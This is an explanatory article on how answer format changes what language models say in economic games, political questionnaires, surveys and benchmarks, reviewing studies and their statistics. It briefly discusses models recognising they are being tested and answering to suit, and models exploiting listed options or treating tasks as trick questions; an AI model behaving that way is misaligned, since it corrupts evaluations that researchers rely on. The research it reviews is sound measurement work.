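# Why Answer Format Changes What Language Models Say: Multiple Choice, Likert Scales and Open-Ended Questions

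## Answer formats and the claim made about them

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Researchers now ask these models many of the questions that psychologists, economists and pollsters ask people, to learn what the models can do, which opinions they express and what they seem to prefer. The researchers must choose a format for the answers, and this choice may produce a format effect, meaning that a model answers the same question differently when only the answer format changes.

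### One question in three forms

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much money a model would share with a stranger.

| Form | What the model reads | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | You have 100 dollars to share with a stranger. How much do you give? | Any amount from 0 to 100 dollars, or a reply in the model's own words |
| Multiple-choice question | You have 100 dollars to share with a stranger. How much do you give? (A) 0 (B) 25 (C) 50 (D) 75 (E) 100 | One of the five options |
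| Likert scale | "If I had 100 dollars to share with a stranger, I would give half." Rate your agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). | A whole number from 1 to 5 |

An open-ended question lists no options. A multiple-choice question lists a fixed set of answers, and the model must pick one. A Likert scale is an ordered set of options for rating agreement or degree. Models sometimes decline to choose, typically responding that an AI has no preferences, so some researchers add a forced-choice prompt, an instruction to pick one of the listed options.

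The Likert version in the table asks a slightly different question from the other two. The researcher had to name an amount to turn "how much" into a statement that a model can agree with, so a reply of 2 could come from a model that would give nothing or from one that would give everything. Part of any gap between the open-ended and Likert answers may come from this change in content.

Multiple choice is easier to match to an open-ended question, but small differences in wording still occur. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a guide to running economic experiments on models, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to divide 100 points between two assets. The open-ended version ends with "What is your allocation?" The multiple-choice version lists 21 possible divisions and ends with "Which is the best?", which suggests that one of them is correct.

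### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next, it computes a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. T is the temperature, a setting the researcher can usually choose. Suppose only the tokens "50" and "40" are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 0 the program always takes "50". Very high temperatures make the two almost equally likely. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A single answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers. For this reason, researchers often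 ask the same question a hundred times, or read the probabilities directly where the model's provider reveals them.

Every word of the prompt affects those scores, including the words in a list of options. Adding "(A) 0 (B) 25 (C) 50" after "How much do you give?" can therefore shift the probabilities of all the model's possible replies. The list also limits which replies count. A model that would have given 40 dollars now has to choose 25 or 50, and this rounding alone can change an average. The model can still write "40", because the limit is only an instruction. Wang and colleagues discarded replies that broke the rules of a task, and they advise researchers to report how many such replies there were.

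With either effect, the researcher sees only that the answer changed. It helps to distinguish the two because the explanations Wang and colleagues propose, of which there are two, concern only what the model reads. Neither is needed to explain an answer that changed because the model's first choice was not on the list.

### Questions with a right answer and questions without one

Tests of ability can be scored against an answer key in any format. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of physics problems in its own words and 75% when it can choose from four options. Blind guessing on the unsolved problems would have added only about 10 points, so it would explain only part of the difference. Measurements of opinion or preference have no such key. If a model gives the stranger 50 dollars in one format and 25 in the other, nothing outside the experiment shows which amount it prefers, or whether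 it has a stable preference.

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between ordinary benchmarks (standard test sets), where researchers adjust prompts to raise accuracy, and their own kind of experiment, where the aim is to observe behaviour. They also use a task that falls in between, dividing points between two assets. No single division is correct, but a series of divisions can contradict one another, and economists score the series for consistency. A drop in that score is a kind of failure even though no single answer was wrong.

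A few terms recur in arguments about format. Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to get a model to show an ability, opinion or preference, and the answer format is part of that procedure. Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, the text from which it learned. A contaminated test may measure memory instead of the intended skill. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested.

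A demand effect is a change in a subject's behaviour caused by the subject's guess about what the experimenter is studying or wants. The term comes from research on people, and experimental economists take care to hide a study's aim to avoid such effects. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brañas-Garza added the sentence "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions and found that people gave more generously. People may have guessed what the experimenter hoped to see, or the sentence may have reminded them that the other person needed the money. This ambiguity is harder to resolve with a language model, because any hint about the purpose of a test is also text that shifts the model's output probabilities.

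### The claim and its premises

Wang and colleagues began by examining 12 published studies that had run economic or psychological experiments on language models. Two used open-ended answers, one used multiple choice and nine used both. They found little agreement on answer format or most other design choices, so they ran their own experiments and made seven recommendations, which they call tactics.

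The sixth tactic concerns answer format. The July 2025 version of the paper suggests that Likert scales or multiple choices "may activate memory in the model training corpus", or may let models "infer experimental purposes and act in a demanding way". The last phrase presumably refers to a demand effect. The paper also says that splitting a continuous range into separate options has lowered some models' performance, and it recommends open-ended answers wherever feasible.

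They make an exception for tasks that need answer options, such as the Linda problem. People read a description of a politically engaged woman called Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The experiment only works if people see both statements together. This exception is awkward because the Linda problem is among the best-known puzzles in psychology, so the worry about memorised material applies to it more than to most.

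The argument behind the sixth tactic has four premises, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. The format of a question changes the answers that a model gives.
2. Recall is one cause: listed options resemble text from training and call it up.
3. Inferred purpose is another cause: the options reveal what the experiment is testing, and the model answers to suit.
4. Open-ended questions avoid both.

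Wang and colleagues' own experiments compared free answers with choices from menus of 21 options, so they provide evidence on whether format changes answers. They included no Likert scale and did not separate recall or inferred purpose from other possible causes. The advice could still be sound even if both explanations are wrong, because a researcher who sees a model become less consistent when it has to pick from a list has a reason to drop the list.

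Inferred purpose involves four steps. The model has to detect that it is in an experiment, infer what the experiment is about, judge which answer would suit it, and give that answer instead of the one it would otherwise give. A model could complete the first two steps without changing its answer.

Other parts of the paper are also hard to reconcile with this chain. When discussing payment, the authors reason that models may have no goals of their own and so are less likely than people to report untruthfully. In an appendix, they doubt that the rules economists use to secure truthful reports, including the rule against demand effects, fully apply to programs that sample from learned probabilities. Elsewhere in the appendices, they describe a milder effect, in which training that rewards a model for pleasing human raters can make it fit its output too closely to the structure the prompt seems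 to call for. They liken this to an experimenter's influence on a human subject. This version does not require the model to guess a study's purpose, and it may be more defensible.

The premise that open-ended questions avoid both problems seems weakest. Wang and colleagues' open-ended prompt tells the model to act as a human decision maker in 25 rounds of decision-making tasks, with one round picked at random to determine the payoff. Texts on experimental economics describe set-ups like this. If a model can recognise an experiment, this prompt gives it many cues even without listed options. And if familiar material can prompt memorised answers, the scenario is at least as familiar as a list of options.

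People show format effects too. *Questionnaires in clinical trials*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, reports some evidence that the response categories offered influence answers to closed questions, and that respondents may avoid the extreme ones. Gai and colleagues (2026), who registered a later stage of Wang and colleagues' project under the same title, added two experiments with human subjects to test whether the design choices affect people in comparable ways. If they do, an explanation that applies only to language models, such as contamination, becomes less necessary, though it could still account for part of the effect.

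### What Kosinski's paper contains

The only source Wang and colleagues cite for the sentence about memory and inferred purposes is Kosinski (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which went through several versions before PNAS published it in 2024. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others know, believe or want. The classic test is a story in which a character holds a false belief. Kosinski gave 40 such tasks to 11 models, with 16 prompts in each task, and counted a task as solved only if the model got all 16 right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

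In the February 2024 preprint, Kosinski rejected open-ended questions because free answers are harder to grade, and had the models complete stories instead. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who cannot see inside reads the label. The model then receives an unfinished sentence about either the contents of the bag or what the character believes. The first word it adds should be "popcorn" for the contents and "chocolate" for the belief. The format also let Kosinski show the probability of each candidate word, which is harder to do with a long free reply.

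That preprint does not support the sentence for which Wang and colleagues cite it. Kosinski does not discuss Likert scales there, or suggest that multiple-choice options trigger memories of training text or that models guess the purpose of an experiment. Kosinski does worry that models could recall the tasks themselves from the many human studies that used them, and wrote new tasks for that reason. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to the published article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that new characters and objects may not be enough if the pattern of the story stays familiar. Their objection applies to any answer format.

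The closest thing to a remark on format is in an earlier version of Kosinski's paper, from 2023. In it, Kosinski calls the story completions open-ended and arguably harder than the multiple-choice questions, often with a yes or no answer, that psychologists ask children. The remark is about difficulty and doesn't mention memory or guessing what the experimenter wants.

The label "open-ended" is loose as well. Wang and colleagues also class Kosinski's format as open-ended, which is accurate in that no list of options follows the story, but the story already contains both candidate words. Kosinski calculated that a model would get three completions right by luck 12.5% of the time. That figure is ½ × ½ × ½, which treats each completion as a choice between two words.

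The abstract of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (PNAS, 2024) does not mention answer format. The article came out some eight months after the February preprint, and a late revision could have added a remark on the subject. Unless one did, the citation supports only the general point that models may have memorised well-known psychological tests. The links from answer options to memory and to a guessed purpose are Wang and colleagues' own conjectures. They word both with "may", and near the end of their paper they concede that how experimental design affects a model's answers remains poorly understood.

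## How much answers change when the format changes

The first premise, that format changes a model's answers, is the easiest of the four to test. Wang and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the Llama and Qwen models have about 8 and 7 billion. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind current ones.

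In the first experiment, a model split 100 points between two assets in each of 25 rounds. The prompt gave the dollar return per point for each asset, which changed every round. Each asset had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. In another version, the model split the points between itself and a stranger. The model could give any split in the open-ended condition, but had to choose from a list of 21 in the multiple-choice condition, ranging from (0, 100) to (100, 0) in steps of 5. Wang and colleagues ran each condition 100 times per model. Earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, including the model's own choices.

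### Scoring choices that have no right answer

Economists measure the consistency of a series of such choices with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, a study of human choices, describes it as the most common indicator of this kind of consistency.

Suppose a subject has 100 points to spend on two goods, A and B, and buys as follows:

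| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 of A, 40 of B | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 of A, 20 of B | 100 | 80 |

In round 1, the subject could have bought the round 2 bundle for 80 points and spent the other 20 on more of either good. By turning that down, it revealed that it prefers 20 of A and 40 of B. In round 2 it revealed the opposite. No stable preference can produce both choices, as long as the subject prefers more to less.

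The CCEI measures how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. With 90 points, the subject could still buy the rejected bundle and have points left over, so the contradiction remains. With 80 points, it would have exactly enough to buy that bundle. The two choices are then compatible, because the subject may like both bundles equally, so the index is 0.80.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, give the formal definition. The CCEI is the largest e for which some well-behaved utility function U (continuous, concave and increasing) satisfies, in every round i,

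U(x_i) ≥ U(x) for every bundle x with p_i · x ≤ e (p_i · x_i)

Here x_i is the bundle bought in round i and p_i is the list of prices, so p_i · x_i is the amount spent.

In the asset task, the "goods" are dollars from each asset. An asset that returns half a dollar per point has a price of 2 points per dollar. Because the two assets are equally likely to pay, 20 dollars from A and 40 from B is the same gamble as 40 from A and 20 from B. The subject in the example spent 100 points on a gamble that was available for 80.

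Human subjects average between 0.881 and 0.980 in the comparable risk experiments that Wang and colleagues cite. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated subjects who chose at random averaged 0.60, although that figure depends on the prices and the number of rounds. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 is therefore larger than it may look.

### What the list did to consistency

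| Model | Risk, open-ended | Risk, multiple-choice | Sharing, open-ended | Sharing, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.916 |

The two small models became less consistent in both versions of the task, and all four drops were statistically significant. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant change.

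The list may have changed the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in ways the CCEI can't detect. The index can show that a model has become erratic, but not whether it has kept the same preference. A subject who always puts 50 points into each asset has a CCEI of 1, and so does one who always puts all 100 into the asset with the higher return. A model could switch from the first habit to the second when the list appears, and its score would not change.

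When Wang and colleagues put all 25 rounds into a single prompt, Qwen fell to 0.739 on risk and Llama to 0.756 on sharing, which is worse than any result with the list. Giving the model a gender, age or occupation had no significant effect on consistency, nor did changing the temperature.

Chen and colleagues had found a larger effect two years earlier in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used a list of 11 options and tested four domains: risk, payments now or later, sharing with a stranger, and a choice between meat and tomatoes. With the list, average scores fell from 0.998 to 0.843 on risk, from 0.997 to 0.908 on timing, from 0.997 to 0.871 on sharing and from 0.999 to 0.780 on food. GPT-3.5 also put everything into one good much more often and responded less to prices.

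Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States. The list made people less consistent too, significantly so on risk and timing, but the drop was smaller than GPT-3.5's. For GPT-3.5, at least, the list was not the only unfamiliar presentation that reduced consistency. Stating prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units" cut its score on sharing from 0.997 to 0.698, even though the answers were still open-ended.

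Wang and colleagues interpret the two sets of results as progress, because the damage seen in GPT-3.5 was gone in GPT-4o. That seems plausible, but the models differ in size and training as well as age, and five models are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### What coarse options can explain

Giving subjects a list of options can lower their CCEI without making their choices more erratic, because the index assumes they could have bought any affordable bundle and a list offers only a few. Chen and colleagues point out that a person with ordinary preferences can fail the consistency test when the options are discrete.

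This can do only limited damage. Suppose a model always prefers more money to less and picks its favourite from the 21 splits. A bundle it chose in another round might cost 47 points in A and 46 points in B at this round's prices, or 93 in total. The 50/50 split on the list buys more of both. The model's favourite must be at least as good as 50/50, so the model really does prefer it to the other bundle. The same reasoning works for any bundle that costs 95 points or less. At least 5 points are left over and the splits are 5 points apart, so some split always buys the bundle and a little more.

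Genuine preferences of this kind can't contradict one another, so only bundles that cost between 95 and 100 points can produce a false contradiction. A consistent chooser therefore can't score below 0.95 with this list. Llama averaged 0.853 and Qwen 0.902 on risk, and both also averaged below 0.95 on sharing. The coarse steps can't explain scores that low, so the small models did choose less consistently.

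By the same argument, the floor with 11 evenly spaced options is 0.90. If Chen and colleagues spaced their options evenly, the grid alone cannot explain why 51% of GPT-3.5's runs on risk and 55% on food scored below 0.9.

Something other than the grid therefore affected the answers, though not necessarily the presence of options itself. In the multiple-choice version of their question, Wang and colleagues also asked which split was "the best", and this wording may have had its own effect.

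### Four games and a missing dollar

Wang and colleagues' second experiment measured preferences directly, with five decisions from four games:

- In the dictator game, the model divides 100 dollars with another player, who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 100 dollars and a responder accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. The model plays each role separately. As responder, it states the smallest amount it would accept.
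- In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of 20 dollars to put into a common project. Every player then receives half of the total contributions.
- In the bomb risk game, the model chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. It earns a dollar per box, or nothing if one of them contains the bomb.

The final question had the same wording in both formats, so these prompts isolate the effect of the list better than those in the budget task. The average answer shifted significantly in 11 of the 20 comparisons (four models, five decisions each), or 55%. Giving the models personas, such as an elderly person or a mathematician, shifted the average answer in 35.7% of comparisons in these games, so the format mattered at least as much as the persona.

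The 55% counts significant shifts but doesn't measure how large they were. Some models gave nearly the same answer every time, and when answers don't vary, even a tiny change is significant. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which as responder named 1 dollar as its minimum in all 100 open-ended runs. This is the textbook answer for a player who cares only about money, since 1 dollar is better than nothing. The multiple-choice list ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, so it didn't include 1, and GPT-4o had to change its answer if it kept to the list. Its average could have stayed at 1 only if it had mixed zeros and higher amounts in exactly the right proportion.

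The change would also be easy to misread, because a model whose rule in both formats was to accept anything above zero could still state a minimum of 5 dollars or 0. A minimum of 5 dollars means turning down offers of 1 to 4 dollars, which looks like a slight concern for fairness, while a minimum of 0 looks like indifference to money.

Rounding can't explain every possible shift. The list for the public goods game contained every whole dollar from 0 to 20, so rounding wouldn't change a whole-dollar answer. GPT-4o consistently gave away 50 dollars in the dictator game and DeepSeek-V3 consistently opened 50 boxes, and both numbers were on the list. A shift in any of these six comparisons, out of 20, would need another cause. Rounding could have contributed in the other 14, which is more than the 11 shifts that occurred, so the count alone doesn't establish that the options changed what the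 models preferred.

The size of a shift helps show whether rounding caused it. Rounding to the nearest $5 moves each answer by at most $2.50, so it can't move the average by more than that. Rounding alone might explain a shift of $1 or $2, but not one of $10.

### Political opinions in a list and in a blog post

The best-known evidence on opinions comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. The test places the respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick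 an option.

Röttger and colleagues first listed the options without telling the models they had to choose one. Most of the ten models rarely gave a valid answer. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr never did, and the fourth GPT model did so once. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral complied most often, giving valid answers to 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the models stressed in 95 that they could not hold an opinion and presented arguments for both sides in 63. A forced-choice prompt removes all such replies from the data, although "I have no view" may have been the model's most representative answer.

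Some forced-choice prompts did not work on some models. The two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. A researcher who reports only valid answers therefore describes only some of the models and propositions tested.

To compare formats, Röttger and colleagues kept the two models that complied most, the Mistral model and a version of GPT-3.5. They gave each model every proposition in ten differently worded multiple-choice prompts and ten open-ended ones. They counted a reversal when a model agreed with a proposition in most prompts of one format and disagreed in most prompts of the other. GPT-3.5 reversed on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal was from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in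 open-ended responses.

Changing only the prompt's wording also produced contradictory answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" in a multiple-choice prompt, but disagreed when asked for its "view". The following table counts the propositions that a model agreed with under at least one prompt and disagreed with under another, alongside the reversals between formats.

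| Model | Contradictions within multiple choice | Contradictions within open-ended | Reversals between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 of 62 | 13 of 62 | 19 of 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 of 62 | 10 of 62 | 23 of 62 |

The first two columns use a much looser standard, since a single stray answer is enough to count, while a reversal requires the majority to change sides. The 19 and 23 reversals therefore suggest that the format has an effect beyond the general instability. Their uniform direction also suggests this, because random variation would probably have moved at least a few propositions from disagreement to agreement.

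Röttger and colleagues report that most changes moved the models towards the economic right and towards libertarian positions, but this may not reflect a change in political outlook. A model that disagrees more often in free text will look more right-wing wherever the test states a left-wing view, and more libertarian wherever it states an authoritarian one. A general tendency to agree when options are listed, or to disagree in essays, would therefore explain the pattern. As Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, the same tendency may also explain why the models contradicted themselves less in the open-ended format, since a model that disagrees with nearly everything rarely contradicts itself.

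The open-ended prompts changed the task as well as removing the options. One told the model that it had decided to start a personal blog and was writing a post about the proposition. Others asked for an opinion piece or for remarks on a podcast. All of them demanded a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", which ruled out a neutral answer. The multiple-choice prompts included the threat about losing a job. The 19 and 23 reversals therefore reflect the combined effect of the options, the role of a public writer and the different kinds of pressure in the prompts.

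This matters a good deal for the premise that options change answers, though it may matter little to someone who wants to know what a model will write in a blog post. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people use them. To test the premise more fairly, researchers could ask "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" with and without the four options, and change nothing else.

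### Percentages on a free scale and in tens

Wang and colleagues compared the models' decisions in the games with those of human players as a group. A survey allows a closer check, because researchers can ask a model to predict one person's answer. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a model predict how individual Europeans over 50 had answered a survey on health, ageing and retirement. The main model was Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. In the fuller version of the task, it read about 175 of a person's other answers before predicting the missing one.

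Two of the questions asked for the percentage chance of living to a certain age and of working full-time after 63. Garzón and colleagues compared a free answer between 0 and 100 with a choice from a list of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The free answers formed a smoother distribution, while the listed ones clustered around a few values. The researchers concluded that the free scale performed better and used it in their main experiments.

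Some clustering is inevitable, because a list of tens reduces 101 whole numbers to 11. Predictions of 67, 70 and 73 all become 70. As with the games, we need to check whether the answers moved further than rounding would take them. Rounding to the nearest ten moves a prediction by at most 5 points, so it couldn't gather answers from across the scale around two or three numbers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Only the free version explained what 0 and 100 meant. For the question about work, the results figure defines both ends of the free scale as meaning that the person will not be working full-time. If the prompt used that wording, the scale made no sense. The paper also reports that the model underestimated the average in both formats, but elsewhere that it overestimated people's chances of survival. The change in the shape of the distribution is the safer finding.

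### Later tests and newer models

None of these experiments put the same question to a model in all three formats. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) comes close on a very small scale, with a yes/no question in place of free text. It tested three OpenAI models on one proposition, that one business model is better than another. Each model judged it 20 times in each of three formats: a yes/no question, a five-point Likert scale and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" to the yes/no question almost every time but leaned towards "Yes" in the other two formats, while o4-mini was fairly consistent across all three. This shows that the effect of format can differ between models, but one proposition can't show how common such reversals are.

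In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) multiple-choice, Likert and open-ended versions of several hundred items. For 158 survey questions about gender, they measured how closely each model's answers matched those of the US public. Mistral's answers were closest to the public's in the multiple-choice and open-ended formats and furthest away on Likert scales, while Gemma's showed the opposite pattern. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, Mistral was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, where the models more often avoided naming either the man or the woman.

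A researcher looking for the model that best represents public opinion would get a different winner from a different format. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. To compare a Likert scale with a multiple-choice question, Merzlyakova and colleagues turned each option into a statement, averaged the model's agreement with each, and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. Suppose a model's average agreement with three options is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The rescaled shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, even if the same model would pick the first option every time from a list. The procedure spreads answers out, which makes them look more like the varied answers of a population. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge this effect and concede that format and task are hard to separate.

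Not all studies find large effects. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes the direction of the effect as disputed. It cites one study in which cultural patterns grew stronger when the answer options were removed, and another, by Moore and colleagues, in which models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text. For the seven models with public weights, some of them a year or two old, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The answers fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched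 cases.

This agreement is well above chance, but in almost three cases in ten the two formats did not give the same side. Some of these mismatches are grading noise, since the models that graded the free text often graded the same reply differently. The questions also weren't always equivalent, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their design does not isolate the effect of format.

The study focused on loaded language, which affected multiple-choice answers more than open-ended ones, a difference that bears on which format to trust. One test swapped politically charged terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", and left the rest of the question unchanged. The seven models with public weights switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open-ended ones. For the three closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. Most of the closed models' multiple-choice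 reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, so recent models can still be unstable. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1%.

Another test added a slanted premise to the question, such as the pressure that immigration puts on public services. Open-ended answers had been less affected by loaded terms, but the slanted premise shifted them more than it shifted closed-format answers for eight of the ten models. Free-text answers to the same prompt also varied more from run to run, partly because the grading added variation of its own.

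## How listed options help, limit and bias an answer

Wang and colleagues' two explanations predict a format effect, but such an effect could easily occur even if both were wrong. A list can give away part of the answer. Models choose some positions and letters more often whatever the options say, being told to reply with only a letter can stop a model from working a problem out, and researchers score free answers and listed ones differently. None of this requires a model to have memorised anything about the test or to guess what the researcher wants. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability.

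### What a list gives away

A model asked for 17 × 24 without options has to multiply. If the options are 312, 408, 415 and 590, it only has to notice that 7 × 4 ends in 8, since 408 is the only option that does too.

Some of the gain from a list is luck, which is easy to estimate. If a model solves a share A of the questions in free text and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

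A + (1 − A) / k

A model that solves 60% of questions in free text should score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70%, with four options if it guesses at random on the rest. If it actually scores 85%, 15 points are unexplained. Partial knowledge could account for much of that gap. If the model can rule out two wrong options on every question it can't solve, it will guess right on half of those questions and score 80%.

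Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, call the points left over after this correction "exploitation". They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. The models ranged from open ones with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and about half were reasoning models, which learn in training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The main comparison was between three procedures:

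- The model sees only the question, reasons and gives its own answer.
- The model sees the question and the options together, reasons and picks one.
- The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one.

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is a mammal?"). Raman and colleagues took some of their questions from *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024), a collection already filtered for questions that work without options, and still had to drop more than a third of them.

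Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Luck can't explain a gap of that size, because blind guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that can't solve any of the questions. When reasoning models were right with the options and wrong without them, they had worked out a wrong answer and then picked the nearest option in only about 23% of cases.

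In another variant, Raman and colleagues replaced one option with "No other option is correct". In a quarter of the four-option questions, this replaced the right answer, so a model that picks the least bad of the other options would get those questions wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option in 58% of the cases where it was correct and a wrong answer in the other 42%. It chose the new option in only 6% of the cases where the right answer was still listed, which suggests that it wasn't simply favouring or avoiding the phrase.

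The distortion mostly went away when a model reasoned about the question before seeing the options and then had to answer with a single letter. Its multiple-choice score was then a good guide to its free-text performance. This remedy doesn't work for models that reason before every reply, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. These models also gain the most from a list, so their scores are the hardest to correct. Raman and colleagues could apply the remedy to the Qwen3 models only because their reasoning can be turned off.

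Writing harder wrong answers does not reliably fix the problem either, according to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* published by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. According to the same summary, the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its mistake.

### Answers without the question

Deleting the question and leaving only the options is a more direct way to measure how much the options reveal about the answer. In 2024, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested four open models this way, and they still beat chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

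Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' reasoning traces to see how they did it. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. One question about heat-releasing reactions had a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model failed.

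More often, the models used knowledge that the question was meant to test. They ruled out false statements, or inferred the missing question and answered it. When a model inferred the question on ARC, its version matched the original in 83% of cases where it chose the right option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that these traces are only limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. They also could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data, though no inferred question matched an original word for word.

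So a model can infer a question from a list of answers. This falls short of what Wang and colleagues suggest, since knowing the question doesn't reveal which answer the researcher hopes for. Raman and colleagues did see some reasoning about the test itself. When they hid the question and included "No other option is correct", reasoning models chose that option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their reasoning traces, the models often treated the task as a trick question. But an ordinary test gives a model less reason for suspicion than a list of answers with no question.

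When a question asks about preferences, the listed options may contain little extra information. In the dictator game, the question already mentions 100 dollars, so a menu from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 adds almost nothing. Information in the options explains higher exam scores well, but it doesn't explain the shifts in Wang and colleagues' games well.

### Order and letters

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of a model choosing an option for its position rather than its content. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. The four options were rotated so that "heat" appeared under each letter in turn.

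| Option under A | Letter of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat | A | highest of the four | same option |
| electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model answered A every time. A researcher who used only the first order would have concluded that it could identify the correct answer. That would have been partly right, because the model gave "heat" nearly all the probability it didn't give to A, but its bias toward A was stronger than its tendency to choose the correct answer.

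The attraction could come from the letter or from the place at the top of the list. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from research papers, shows the same ambiguity with the last option, D, which its system chose for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. The remedy, asking each question with the options in three orders and taking a majority vote, raised accuracy on a separate set of questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, but that gain came from just two changed answers. Reordering the option texts can't show whether the letter or the position is responsible, because D stays last. To find out, a researcher would have to leave the options in place and change their labels.

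The literature has not settled the matter. *GYROval* cites one study in which letters mattered more than positions, and another in which 43 models favoured A even after the researchers shuffled the options. It notes that telling a model about the shuffling, or asking it to reason step by step, doesn't remove the bias. Newer models seem less prone to it. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models picked the best of several candidate answers to questions about videos. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed less bias than the others but still showed some.

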